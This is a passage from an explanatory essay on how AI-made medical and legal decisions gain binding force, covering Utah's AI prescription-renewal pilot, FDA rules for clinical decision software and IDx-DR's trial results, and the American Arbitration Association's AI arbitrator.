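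Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now passes to doctors. That means choosing how much risk to accept, a kind of choice that Albright separates from prediction. A looser threshold would spare some patients a needless consultation but also let through some renewals that a doctor would have stopped. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after it is adopted, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

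### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla's system goes further because it chooses a treatment the patient may never have had. It scores her acne from a scan of her face, then uses the score and her medical history to pick one of eight creams or other topical treatments. The likely side effects are mild, mostly redness, dryness or peeling.

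The state seems to have responded to some of the criticism of the first pilot. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also brought in third-party evaluators and signed agreements with two large health systems to test more tools. The state has shortened Doctronic's drug list too, although accounts differ on whether it removed one drug, two or several.

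### Support and autonomy under federal law

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also give its recommendations to a health professional. She must be able to review the basis for them independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

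*Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's guidance, explains how the agency applies these conditions. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific treatment instruction, rather than a set of options, fell outside the exemption. In January 2026 the agency said it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Software that says "Give antibiotics" can therefore avoid regulation as a device when that is the only appropriate option and the doctor can check the reasons behind it. This is close to Habgood-Coote's test for advice.

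Doctronic's later stages would not easily fit the exemption, because no professional would review the AI's reasons before the order went out. The company's executives consider the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told him it had not authorised any AI chatbots. In January it had declined to comment on the pilot to Politico, saying the issue was outside its purview.

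In April 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A primary care clinic takes the photographs and receives one of two results: more than mild disease detected, with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, or not detected, with a recommendation to screen again in 12 months. Each result combines an assertion about the eye with a directive about what to do next.

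Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the device on patients at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre, which used more detailed images. The FDA based its decision on 819 patients. The device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5 per cent). After a false alarm, the patient sees a specialist, who will probably correct the error. The 25 missed patients are worse off, because after a negative result they may go a year without another eye exam.

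The researchers who tested IDx-DR set minimum accuracy targets in advance, and the company had to meet them before it could sell the device. Utah is collecting much of its evidence while patients use the service, although doctors' review makes the first stage safer. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills before launch. A trial like the one for IDx-DR would also need a better standard than agreement with Doctronic's reviewers, such as agreement with independent doctors who interview the patients and see their full records.

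### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private decision-maker's award instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it.

The AAA built the system using past construction awards and guidance from human arbitrators. The AI sorts the claims and evidence, and the parties can check its summary of their positions. It then assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes anything she thinks is wrong and signs the final award. The chance to correct the summary may matter to the parties, because Chen and colleagues found that people rate algorithmic decisions as fairer after a hearing.

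The draft is advisory until the arbitrator signs it, much as Doctronic's approval is advisory until a doctor accepts it. But a signed award is much harder to undo than a renewal. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can turn the award into an enforceable judgment and may set it aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator who exceeded her powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts is generally not enough. If the AI overlooks an invoice and the arbitrator does not notice, the contractor may have no way to recover the money. The arbitrator reviewing the draft therefore has to catch errors that an appeal court would normally correct in a lawsuit.

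### Where the binding force comes from

Utah's agreement allows Doctronic to authorise renewals through its AI. The state promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a clinician merely because her name appears as the prescriber on a renewal the AI decided. An order can therefore carry a doctor's name although no doctor has considered it. The majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* would make it hard to say who had made the decision. A pharmacist would still treat the order as valid, which fits Justice Kerr's test more closely. The state's promises lapse if either the state or the company ends the agreement.

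The authorisation for IDx-DR lets the company sell the device for a particular use. It does not require doctors to follow a result or patients to attend a specialist appointment. The results take effect because clinics use the device in place of a specialist's reading, so a patient with a negative result is usually not referred before the next screening. If a clinic sent every patient to a specialist anyway, the same result would only be advisory.

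An arbitration award binds the parties because they agreed beforehand to accept it, and courts enforce that agreement. Doctronic's patients also consent to using the AI, but they can still refuse to take the pills, while a contractor who loses in arbitration can't refuse the award in the same way. This makes it more important that both sides in arbitration understand the AI's role before they agree, especially if one of them drafted the contract.

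Responsibility for mistakes also differs. American courts generally protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their awards. Utah's agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance for the AI. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement.
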